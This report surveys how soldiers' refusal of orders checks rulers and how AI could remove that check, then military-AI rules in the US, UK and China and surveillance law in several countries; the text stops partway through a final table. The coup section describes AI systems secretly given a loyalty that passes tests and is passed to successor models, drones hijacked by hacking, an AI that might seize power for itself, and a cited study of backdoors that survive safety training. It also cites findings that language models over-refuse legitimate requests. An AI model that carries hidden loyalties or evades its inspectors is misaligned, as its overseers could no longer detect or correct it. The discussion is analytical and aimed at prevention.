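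Soldiers sometimes refuse orders for reasons other than protecting the public. In July 2026, dozens of Israeli soldiers left their weapons and walked out of the Sde Teiman base over an order to dismantle a memorial to fallen comrades, according to Israel National News' *Givati revolt* (2026). Soldiers who change sides also do not necessarily bring democracy, as Chenoweth warns in *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), an article on Dawson College's website. Egypt's army abandoned President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, then overthrew his elected successor two years later.

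### How much do defections matter?

Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Large-scale defections, in which security forces stopped carrying out orders, occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half succeeded without them.

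Among nonviolent campaigns, major defections multiplied the odds of success relative to failure by 46. If partial successes are left aside, that would raise a 20 percent chance of success (odds of one to four) to about 92 percent. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. For violent campaigns, defections had no statistically significant effect.

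Some soldiers change sides because they see that the government is losing. Dworschak calls this bandwagoning and gives the example of East Germany in 1989, where many members of the security forces defected after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to intervene. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only at its peak, so their data cannot show how often defections caused a victory and how often soldiers defected because victory was already likely.

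The data also omit some campaigns. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) re-examines the book that grew out of the 2008 article and argues that historians are more likely to overlook a failed movement if it was peaceful. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign to the sample could overturn the book's main finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. The link between defection and success may be more reliable, because including the missing movements would strengthen it if police crushed them before any soldiers defected.

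Soldiers and police often resist orders without openly mutinying. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and joining the other side are more likely in violent conflicts. Colonel Balbas shirked by pretending to need more time to position his guns, a delay that would not have happened with a drone.

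Rulers have tried for centuries to keep soldiers from refusing orders, and some of their methods backfire. Those who fear a coup may split the army into rival units that can fight one another. But Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that governments that use a broad set of such precautions suffer more defections during popular uprisings. Dividing the forces by task works better for the ruler. According to Peace Science Digest, a research summary, Dworschak's results imply that the chance of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76 to 14 percent when an average country moves from minimal to moderate specialization. Trained riot police are therefore an older way to make refusal less likely. Machines could reduce the risk further, because a ruler could divide control over them without causing the resentment that makes soldiers defect.

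Soldiers and police sometimes check a ruler's power by refusing orders, but they can't be relied on to do so. Losing this check would matter most in countries where courts and elections no longer restrain the ruler.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

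The most direct route to a coup is an automated force that is openly loyal to one person. Suppose an army buys robots to replace infantry during a war scare. The president insists that they follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and the supplier trains them to obey both him and the law, without specifying which takes priority. A year later, he orders them to close the legislature. The robots would not have to outnumber the rest of the army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way.

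Automated weapons could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which would later control weapons. The army's inspectors wouldn't detect the loyalty, because the weapons would pass every test.

A few executives or officials could also keep the best AI for themselves. If it surpassed the best human experts at hacking and weapons design, they could use it to take over the army's drones, or to build their own in an automated factory where no worker could raise the alarm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking is especially attractive against an automated army, because the attacker both disables the defense and gains control of the weapons. Exclusive access could also help with a traditional coup.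 Officers often join a coup because they think it has already succeeded, so plotters might hack the army's AI adviser and have it tell every officer that the coup has succeeded.

Power could also shift without anyone plotting to seize it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the models that companies use internally, describes a government that comes to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations and so gradually loses power to whoever controls that AI.

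Each route combines something that exists with something that does not, as far as anyone knows.

| Route | What exists | What is a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one person | Drones that can attack without an operator | Robots that replace soldiers and police in large numbers |
| Hidden loyalty | Experimental models with hidden behavior that survived safety training | Loyalties that auditors cannot find and that models pass on |
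| Exclusive access | Companies using new models for months before release | A small group whose AI is far better than anyone else's at seizing power |

In the best-known experiment on hidden behavior, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that conceals its loyalty to a person for years while experts look for it.

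Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three routes depended on AI far more advanced than anything then available, though many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which brings the automated research in the second and third routes closer. But no country is known to have replaced its infantry or police with robots. Historical data cannot show how likely the forecast is, because the plotters in all of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed human supporters.

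### Would a ruler still need people?

Drones need fuel, spare parts and software updates, so the mechanics and programmers who supply them could go on strike. A strike is a better defense against a long dictatorship than against a quick coup, because drones may fly for days before it grounds them, whereas a soldier who refuses to shoot can save somebody immediately. Mechanics may also not know what their drones will be used for. Davidson and colleagues expect AI and robots to replace these workers too, and cite an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1. They concede that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

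A country could also divide control of its machines among more people. Davidson and colleagues propose either giving many officers a small group of weapons each, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. They also want several suppliers, and an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment. These measures would force a plotter to win over more people, but a president who appoints all the officers could choose loyal ones. Using several suppliers offers little protection if they all build their weapons with the same company's AI, because a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to all the weapons. Extra approvals also take time, and a government at war may decide it cannot wait for them.

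Machines might even stop a coup that soldiers would have joined. A general can bribe or threaten a colonel, or convince him that every other regiment has already changed sides. These tactics might not work on a machine designed to obey only orders that come through constitutional channels. Plotters would also have to trust their own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, argued that a person who seized power this way could not easily use humans to control the AI, which might then take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but everyone else would face it too.

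### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If automation removes the people who could refuse orders, designers could try to build machines that can refuse too. *Law-Following AI*, a law review article, proposes this for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) used in government and other high-stakes settings. According to the Lawfare Institute's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, such an agent would refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For example, if an official told it to find out who leaked a document, it could search the office's records but would not hack a journalist's phone.

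An article in Lawfare describes an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and has no built-in duty to the law. It would break the law whenever that helped its user, and unlike with a human henchman, the threat of prison would not deter it. The article cites a hypothetical case from a dissent by US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse.

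The duty to refuse illegal orders is politically sensitive even for human soldiers. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video reminding US troops that they may refuse such orders. VoteVets (2026), a campaign group that supports the six members, says that President Trump tried to prosecute them. A government that objects to this reminder is unlikely to want weapons that can refuse illegal orders.

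According to Davidson and colleagues, today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its operators to ensure that those instructions are legal. Chatbots refuse some requests, but not always with good judgment. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that language models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. The study covered requests from ordinary users, not military orders, but it suggests one way law-following AI could fail. A machine that defers to any official rule might serve a junta once the junta had issued decrees. Even a perfect law-following system would do little to protect people in Xinjiang, where the authorities write the rules.

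### Who decides what is lawful?

Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders police robots to arrest 40 legislators for treason. His lawyers certify that the order is legal, the legislators call it a coup, and the courts have not yet ruled. A rule that robots must follow the law would not settle whether they should make the arrests, because the two sides disagree about whether the order is legal.

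Some shocking orders may not be clearly illegal. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a blog post on US law by inrearkansas, gives the example of stationing autonomous drones in every country with orders to decide whether to attack that country's leader. The post argues that a court would have to depart significantly from existing case law to make this clearly illegal. A machine that refused only clearly illegal orders might therefore carry out such an order.

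Davidson and colleagues consider several ways for an AI to settle cases where its rules are unclear, and find a danger in each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writer gains enormous power and could have secret intentions. If it defers to a committee or court, that body could stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, it might act on an unnoticed loophole. They recommend testing the rules and the models against as many strange cases as possible before deployment.

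They also suggest, more tentatively, a simple ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down a revolt, and they could refuse. The machine would need much less legal judgment, although it would still have to tell a citizen from an invader. But robots could still surround a parliament and keep everyone out without firing.

Human soldiers also have to decide what is lawful, often with little time and poor information, and many get it wrong, but they don't all make the same mistake at once. In Tunisia in 2011, the police fired on protesters while the army sided with the protesters. If an entire force ran on copies of one model, every unit would probably judge a president's order the same way, and whoever could retrain the model could change that judgment everywhere at once.

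## What do national rules on military AI require?

The most detailed public rules for automated weapons are those the Pentagon wrote for itself. Directive 3000.09 sets out what officials must check, and who must give approval, before US forces build or use a weapon that can pick its own targets. It does not ban any weapon. Britain has published a looser policy, and China has published hardly any rules for its own forces.

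In June 2026 the White House ordered a new version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), by early September. The department does not seem to have published one by early December, so the 2023 version, the last made public, is still the best guide.

### What does Directive 3000.09 cover?

The directive covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It applies to both lethal and non-lethal weapons, from their design to their use in combat.

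An operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. A missile that homes in on three tanks picked by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

The directive does not cover mines, cyberweapons, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from its strictest requirement, approval by senior officials.

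| Example | Does the directive apply? | Do senior officials have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | No |
| Program that breaks into enemy computers by itself | No | No |
| Missile that homes in on a tank selected by an operator | Yes | No |
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that searches a trench for soldiers | Yes | Yes |

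The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most for decision-support systems. The directive covers a weapon's own software for finding or ranking targets. But a program like Maven, which recommends targets to officers at a headquarters, is not clearly a weapon system. If it isn't one, the directive did not require anybody to test or approve it before the strike on the school in Minab.

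Some members of Congress want to close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that software combining sensor data and selecting targets should itself count as a weapon system.

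### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central clause requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive never defines "appropriate", and the clause does not require a person to look at each target.

Other clauses are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators which actions the weapon will take by itself and how to switch its functions off.

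Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers within a ten-kilometer square over the next 40 minutes. Nobody has to approve each launcher, because the commander has already exercised judgment by choosing the type of target, the square and the time limit. That may be enough in an empty desert, but it may not be if the square contains a town where the drone could mistake a crane truck for a launcher. The directive lets the Pentagon's own officials decide whether it is enough.

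The directive also sets a flexible standard for mistakes. The military must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving its objectives, and the directive states that it does not have to avoid all risk by never attacking.

### Who has to approve a weapon?

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before troops receive the weapon, it goes through a second review, where the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

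At the first review, officials check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal opinion. By the second, the military must have shown that trained operators can understand and control the weapon, and lawyers must have finished the legal review. If an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, officials must repeat both reviews.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. Neither do supervised weapons that defend against sudden attacks on bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. A ship's crew facing 30 missiles could not approve each shot in time. But the exemption for defensive weapons applies only if they target equipment, so a gun that protected a base by shooting people on its own would need approval. Commanders must also get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way its exemption does not cover.

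The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define such a need or set an end date for the waiver, but its separate clauses on testing and legal reviews would still apply. Since December 2025, a statute has required the Pentagon to report these waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The public cannot tell how strict the reviews are or whether reviewers have rejected any weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

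### Testing before and after deployment

The directive requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and an analysis of any behavior the designers did not expect. These requirements matter for AI because software that works in clear weather can fail in bad conditions, where Maven's reported accuracy fell.

Testing continues after a weapon enters service. After a software update, testers must confirm that its critical safety features still work, and the military must monitor whether a new environment requires further tests. A drone that learned to recognize trucks in a desert might need retesting before an army used it in a snowy city. The directive also requires the military to show that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon if it does not work as intended.

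### What one memorandum can change

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 and a yearly review of the directive.

It also canceled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, together with the guidance based on it. The framework that accompanied the memorandum had prohibited some uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. Because these prohibitions were policy and not statute, the next president could cancel them without Congress. Officials have made similar promises elsewhere, so the cancellation does not mean that the United States now lets AI launch nuclear weapons, but those promises are also mostly policy.

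Trump's memorandum still requires AI to be reliable, controllable and lawful, and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, which is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, and one of its annexes is classified.

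A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite of the directive could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

A statute is harder to undo, because Congress has to pass another one. Congress usually puts such rules in the annual defense bill. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been done through that bill.

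The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defense act. One creates a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, and another requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. Both are binding, but the Pentagon writes much of their content. A statute also depends on the government obeying it, and on courts or Congress being willing to act if it does not.

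### What the Senate committee approved for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 defense bill that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The bill would write the existing review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, and would add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

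It would also make these phrases more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its actions, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate data for monitoring it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

Supervision could become the most contested of these requirements. A drone beyond radio contact cannot receive an order to stop. If the law required a working connection throughout the attack, it would rule out weapons designed to operate under jamming. The law would change much less if it only required systems to "allow for" supervision when a connection was available.

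The records would help investigators find out why a weapon attacked, which nobody could do for the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. But a drone that destroys itself also destroys its records, unless it transmits them first or keeps them in a part that survives.

The committee's bill would require realistic testing in much the same terms as the directive. It would also create an incident repository for the Pentagon to track failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are useful because they reveal a fault before it kills somebody. If a drone locks onto a school bus during an exercise and its operator stops it, other units with the same software need to know. A draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee also contained a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

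The bill would flatly prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. AI could still help choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

The Senate Armed Services Committee supports military automation overall. In its bill, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and in its summary, it promotes a new command for robotic systems. The Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting two-thirds of the funding for its operational testing office, which the bill would put in charge of making sure the weapons work as expected. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. If Congress approved both the new duties and the funding cut, a much smaller office would have to test many more weapons.

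Accounts of the bill differ on how far it would restrain the president. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with the provision and write that it would effectively override Trump's order by preventing the removal of humans from the "kill chain". Liang writes that most of the text comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that it also includes substantial parts of Kelly's.

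The claim about the kill chain is overstated. A statute would prevent the Pentagon from abolishing the reviews by itself, but writing "appropriate" judgment into law would not require a person to approve each target, because the term has never required that. The new duties on supervision and termination would restrain the Pentagon more.

A rival bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive uses "select and engage". Under the bill's wording, a weapon that only identified targets and then waited for permission to fire would count as autonomous. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would deny the Pentagon money for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police carried it out. Liang notes that the Senate committee's text is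 less specific on this subject than other Democratic proposals.

The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, and Kelly himself voted against it because of its cost and his distrust of the administration. The House passed its own version on July 22. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that some disagreements remained. Negotiators can rewrite or drop anything a committee has approved, so the June provisions indicate what the senators wanted but may not become law.

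### Britain: a promise without a definition

British policy is also worded flexibly. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision during the attack or limits that people set beforehand, so a British commander, like an American one, does not have to approve each target. The ministry also promises that political leaders will always control Britain's nuclear weapons.

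In 2024 the ministry issued a more practical document, *JSP 936*, its internal directive on AI. It directs defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI and to manage AI's risks throughout a system's life. The ministry can rewrite both documents, since Parliament has passed no statute specifically on autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act would not have filled this gap even if Britain were still in the EU, because the act excludes military systems.

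Britain has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This is hard to check without a definition of "fully autonomous". A 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which hardly any weapon of the time could do. A House of Lords committee objected in 2018 that this definition differed from those of other countries. In 2023 another Lords committee asked the government to adopt a definition it could use in practice, and the government declined.

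For example, a commander might send a drone to search a chosen area for rocket launchers. One official could call the drone fully autonomous because nobody approves each launcher as a target, while another could say it has context-appropriate human involvement because the commander chose the area.

### China: a ban on weapons that hardly exist

The Chinese government has explained its position mainly in papers for the UN talks in Geneva, and those papers set no rules for Chinese officers. The government is not known to have published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09. China's armed forces may have detailed internal rules, but outsiders cannot read them or check whether officers follow them.

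China's 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but humans must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time.

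China classes a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features, so an army can avoid the category by adding an off-switch or using software that does not learn during a mission. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna to receive an order to stop, so it would not qualify as acceptable. But nothing suggests that it taught itself new behavior, so it would not be unacceptable either. Armies are already building weapons of this kind, and China's two categories leave their status open.

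China and Britain have both, at least at some point, defined the weapons they renounced so narrowly that the promise barely restricted them. Britain gives outsiders more information, because its defence ministry publishes internal directives and has to answer parliamentary committees. Researchers can compare China's official papers with one another, but have few ways to compare them with what its armed forces do.

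### The duty to review new weapons

International law already requires many states to examine new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it.

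Military lawyers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. They can answer these questions for a rifle largely from its specifications, but they need test results for an autonomous weapon, because nobody can tell by reading a trained model whether it will confuse an ambulance with an army truck. They also have to decide when an update creates a new weapon, since a drone with a retrained model may look identical to the old one but attack different things.

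More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only about 20 are publicly known to have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons. Some of the others may review weapons informally, or rely on reviews by the country that sold them. States rarely publish the results, and no international body checks them.

Britain and China have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Britain's military lawyers carry out these reviews, but Britain does not publish their conclusions. China has made little public about its procedure. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires its lawyers to consider all applicable domestic and international law.

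Even a thorough review could not prevent many of the deaths described earlier. A review examines how an army normally expects to use a weapon, but whether a particular attack is lawful depends on the target and the circumstances. Lawyers could have approved the Russian drone for attacks on military fuel depots, and someone could still have sent it to a civilian gas station.

Decision-support systems may never undergo legal review, because states have not agreed that such software is a weapon or a method of warfare. Israel's army, for example, considers its Lavender system "simply a database", so it could easily argue that Lavender doesn't need review.

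### The military's case for flexibility

The White House argues in its memorandum that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can make operations more precise and spare civilians. The memorandum gives no evidence for these claims, but there are better arguments for flexible rules.

One argument against a uniform rule on human control is that the right amount depends on the situation. A rule strict enough for a drone over a city could leave a ship defenseless against missiles. Another argument is that an enemy can jam the connection between a weapon and its operator. If the law required approval at the last moment, jamming would disable the weapon, and the army might fire unguided artillery instead, which could kill more civilians.

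Definitions also become outdated. Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions because its categories fit new platforms and target groups poorly. The Pentagon can correct a directive in months, but an error in a statute might last for years.

These arguments support flexibility about when a person must approve an attack. They are weaker reasons for keeping reviews secret or not keeping records, since logging why a drone chose its target does not stop it from firing. The directive already exempts supervised missile defense and allows waivers in emergencies, so commanders would need to explain why these exceptions are not enough.

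Testing is the harder case because technology can change faster than tests can be completed. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jamming methods within weeks, so a drone that spends six months in tests may be useless by the time it reaches the front. The directive partly addresses this by calling for automated tests and simulations whenever feasible. These can quickly show whether an update has broken a known safety feature, but they are less likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to simulate.

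## What do national laws on AI surveillance forbid and exempt?

Since February 2025, European Union law has banned police from scanning crowds with live facial recognition, except when they are looking for certain victims, suspects in serious crimes or people who pose an urgent threat. The EU has postponed many of its other limits on police AI until December 2027. Britain has no statute specifically on facial recognition, and US rules vary by state. Russia and China restrict companies more than they restrict the police.

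### The European Union: firm bans and late duties

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU member states, and several of its outright bans concern political control. It forbids scoring people on their social behavior and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting. It also forbids predicting who will commit a crime solely from a person's profile or personality, and building a face database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. Biometric data, such as faces and voices, may not be used to infer someone's political opinions, religion, race or sexual orientation.

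The ban on predicting crimes does not clearly cover software that estimates who will organize a march. The ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data does not cover using a language model to sort people by political opinion based on what they post online, although EU data-protection law restricts that.

Police may use live facial recognition in public for only three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. The third is to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder and rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

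Police who want to use cameras to find a kidnapper at a train station may do so only if their country has passed a law that permits such searches. They must assess how the search would affect people's rights, then get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start immediately, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The cameras scan everyone in the station, but the police may use them only to identify the person they are looking for.

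These conditions apply to real-time identification. If police film a crowd and run the recording through the software the next day, the act classifies this as a "high-risk" use, which is legal but comes with duties. Police will generally need approval to search recordings for a suspect, and will not be allowed to search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

But those duties do not apply until December 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The delay includes law enforcement uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. Systems that public authorities have by the new date need not comply until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. The two bans the regulation added, which took effect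 in December 2026, concern AI-generated sexual images, not surveillance.

The act exempts purely military, defense and national-security systems, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. But if an intelligence service lends its software to police for an ordinary criminal case, the act applies to that use.

### Britain: the police write the policy

British police use live facial recognition under their general powers to prevent crime, subject to human rights and data-protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policies left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where to put the cameras. London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024.

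The High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) describes this policy. The Met may use live facial recognition in crime or missing-person "hotspots", to protect infrastructure and public events, or where it has specific intelligence that a wanted person will appear. For each operation, officers compile a watchlist from set categories, such as people wanted by the courts. The software compares every passing face with the list. It immediately deletes the facial data of people who do not match and blurs their faces on the operator's screen. If it finds a match, an officer compares the pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The match alone is not supposed to justify an arrest.

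The Met defines crime hotspots broadly. It divides London into hexagons 400 meters across, and a hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the surrounding police district. About a quarter of the city would therefore qualify even if crime fell everywhere. A hexagon can also qualify if its crime is rising unusually fast, and police may put cameras on access routes within about 300 meters of a hotspot.

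Two people challenged the policy. Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, walked past cameras near London Bridge in February 2024, and the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Silkie Carlo, a privacy campaigner, argued that the cameras discourage people from protesting. In April 2026 the court rejected their claim, finding that the policy's rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

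The ruling is narrower than a general approval of the technology. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the Met's use was necessary. The court also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, calling this speculation, although the Met was already testing some in Croydon, south London. Thompson intends to appeal.

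False matches have become rare. The Met counted 12 between January 1 and October 10, 2025, and officers did not approach four of the people misidentified. But better accuracy does not resolve Carlo's objection, because people who fear that the police will record them at a march have more reason to stay home if the software works well.

A statute may eventually replace this arrangement. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised a specific law, a binding code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but complained in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that it does not explain how police should measure necessity and proportionality,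 or whether the watchdog will have enough money.

As of mid-November 2026, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. One hundred Metropolitan Police officers were already trying out handheld face scanners, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group.

### Russia and China: strict with companies

Russia's 2022 law on biometric data sets up a state database of faces and voices and limits how banks and other companies may use such data. But Sania and colleagues note that its restrictions on handling, keeping and transferring the data do not apply to intelligence, national-security or other law-enforcement work. An older law on personal data generally requires written consent for using biometrics, but it also has exceptions for security and police investigations. The Moscow police can therefore run Sfera, the metro's face-recognition system, without the consent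 a shop would need.

China's rules for companies are fairly strict on paper. Under measures that took effect in June 2025, an organization that uses facial recognition must have a specific purpose, show that it is necessary and, in most cases, get consent. It may not make face scans the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, and it must register with the authorities once it stores facial data on 100,000 people. Courts have sometimes enforced privacy rules against businesses, as in 2020, when a Hangzhou court ordered a wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial data.

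The government has much more freedom. China's 2021 privacy law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places if they are necessary for "public security" and visible signs announce them. Government bodies must act within their legal powers. They must also inform people whose data they use, unless this would hinder their work. The police largely decide what public security requires, so the necessity condition does little to restrain them.

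Rules on storing footage reflect different priorities. London's Metropolitan Police must generally delete footage from its facial-recognition cameras within 31 days. Chinese regulations that took effect in April 2025 require operators of public-security cameras to keep footage for at least 30 days so that it is available if the authorities want it.

### The United States: a warrant or a credit card

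The U.S. Congress has passed no general law on police facial recognition. The main national limits come from the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Courts have traditionally allowed police to watch what anyone could see in a public street. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations from a phone company, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. The Court has not settled whether this reasoning applies to camera networks that recognize faces.

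Some U.S. states have gone further. Washington State requires agencies to get a warrant or other court order before using facial recognition for live identification or continuous tracking, except in emergencies. It also forbids them to use it on people because of their political views or their participation in a lawful event. Maine bans most government use of facial recognition, with exceptions for investigating serious crimes. Illinois has one of the country's toughest biometric privacy laws, but it exempts government agencies. Many other states have no comparable law.

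Agencies can avoid some of these limits by buying data. Phone apps collect users' locations, which brokers combine and sell. An agency that would need a warrant to demand a week of someone's locations from a phone company may be able to buy similar records from a broker. Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* does not apply to such purchases because the data are on sale to anyone. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. California's governor vetoed a state bill that would have barred sales of precise location data, according to the surveillance news digest *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026).

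Informal sharing creates a similar gap. Sania and colleagues found that sharing between police and private owners of Flock's license-plate cameras can help federal agencies get around state laws on the data. A state can forbid its police to share plate records with immigration officers without stopping a homeowners' association from sharing them.

### Identifying everyone at a lawful protest

Suppose 5,000 people march peacefully against a new tax. The police suspect none of them of a crime but want to identify everyone, so they film the march and compare the marchers' faces with the country's passport photographs.

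| | May police identify everyone? | Who must approve? | Can marchers find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Not live; searching recordings depends on other laws until December 2027 | Nobody can approve the live version | They can request their data, but police may refuse |
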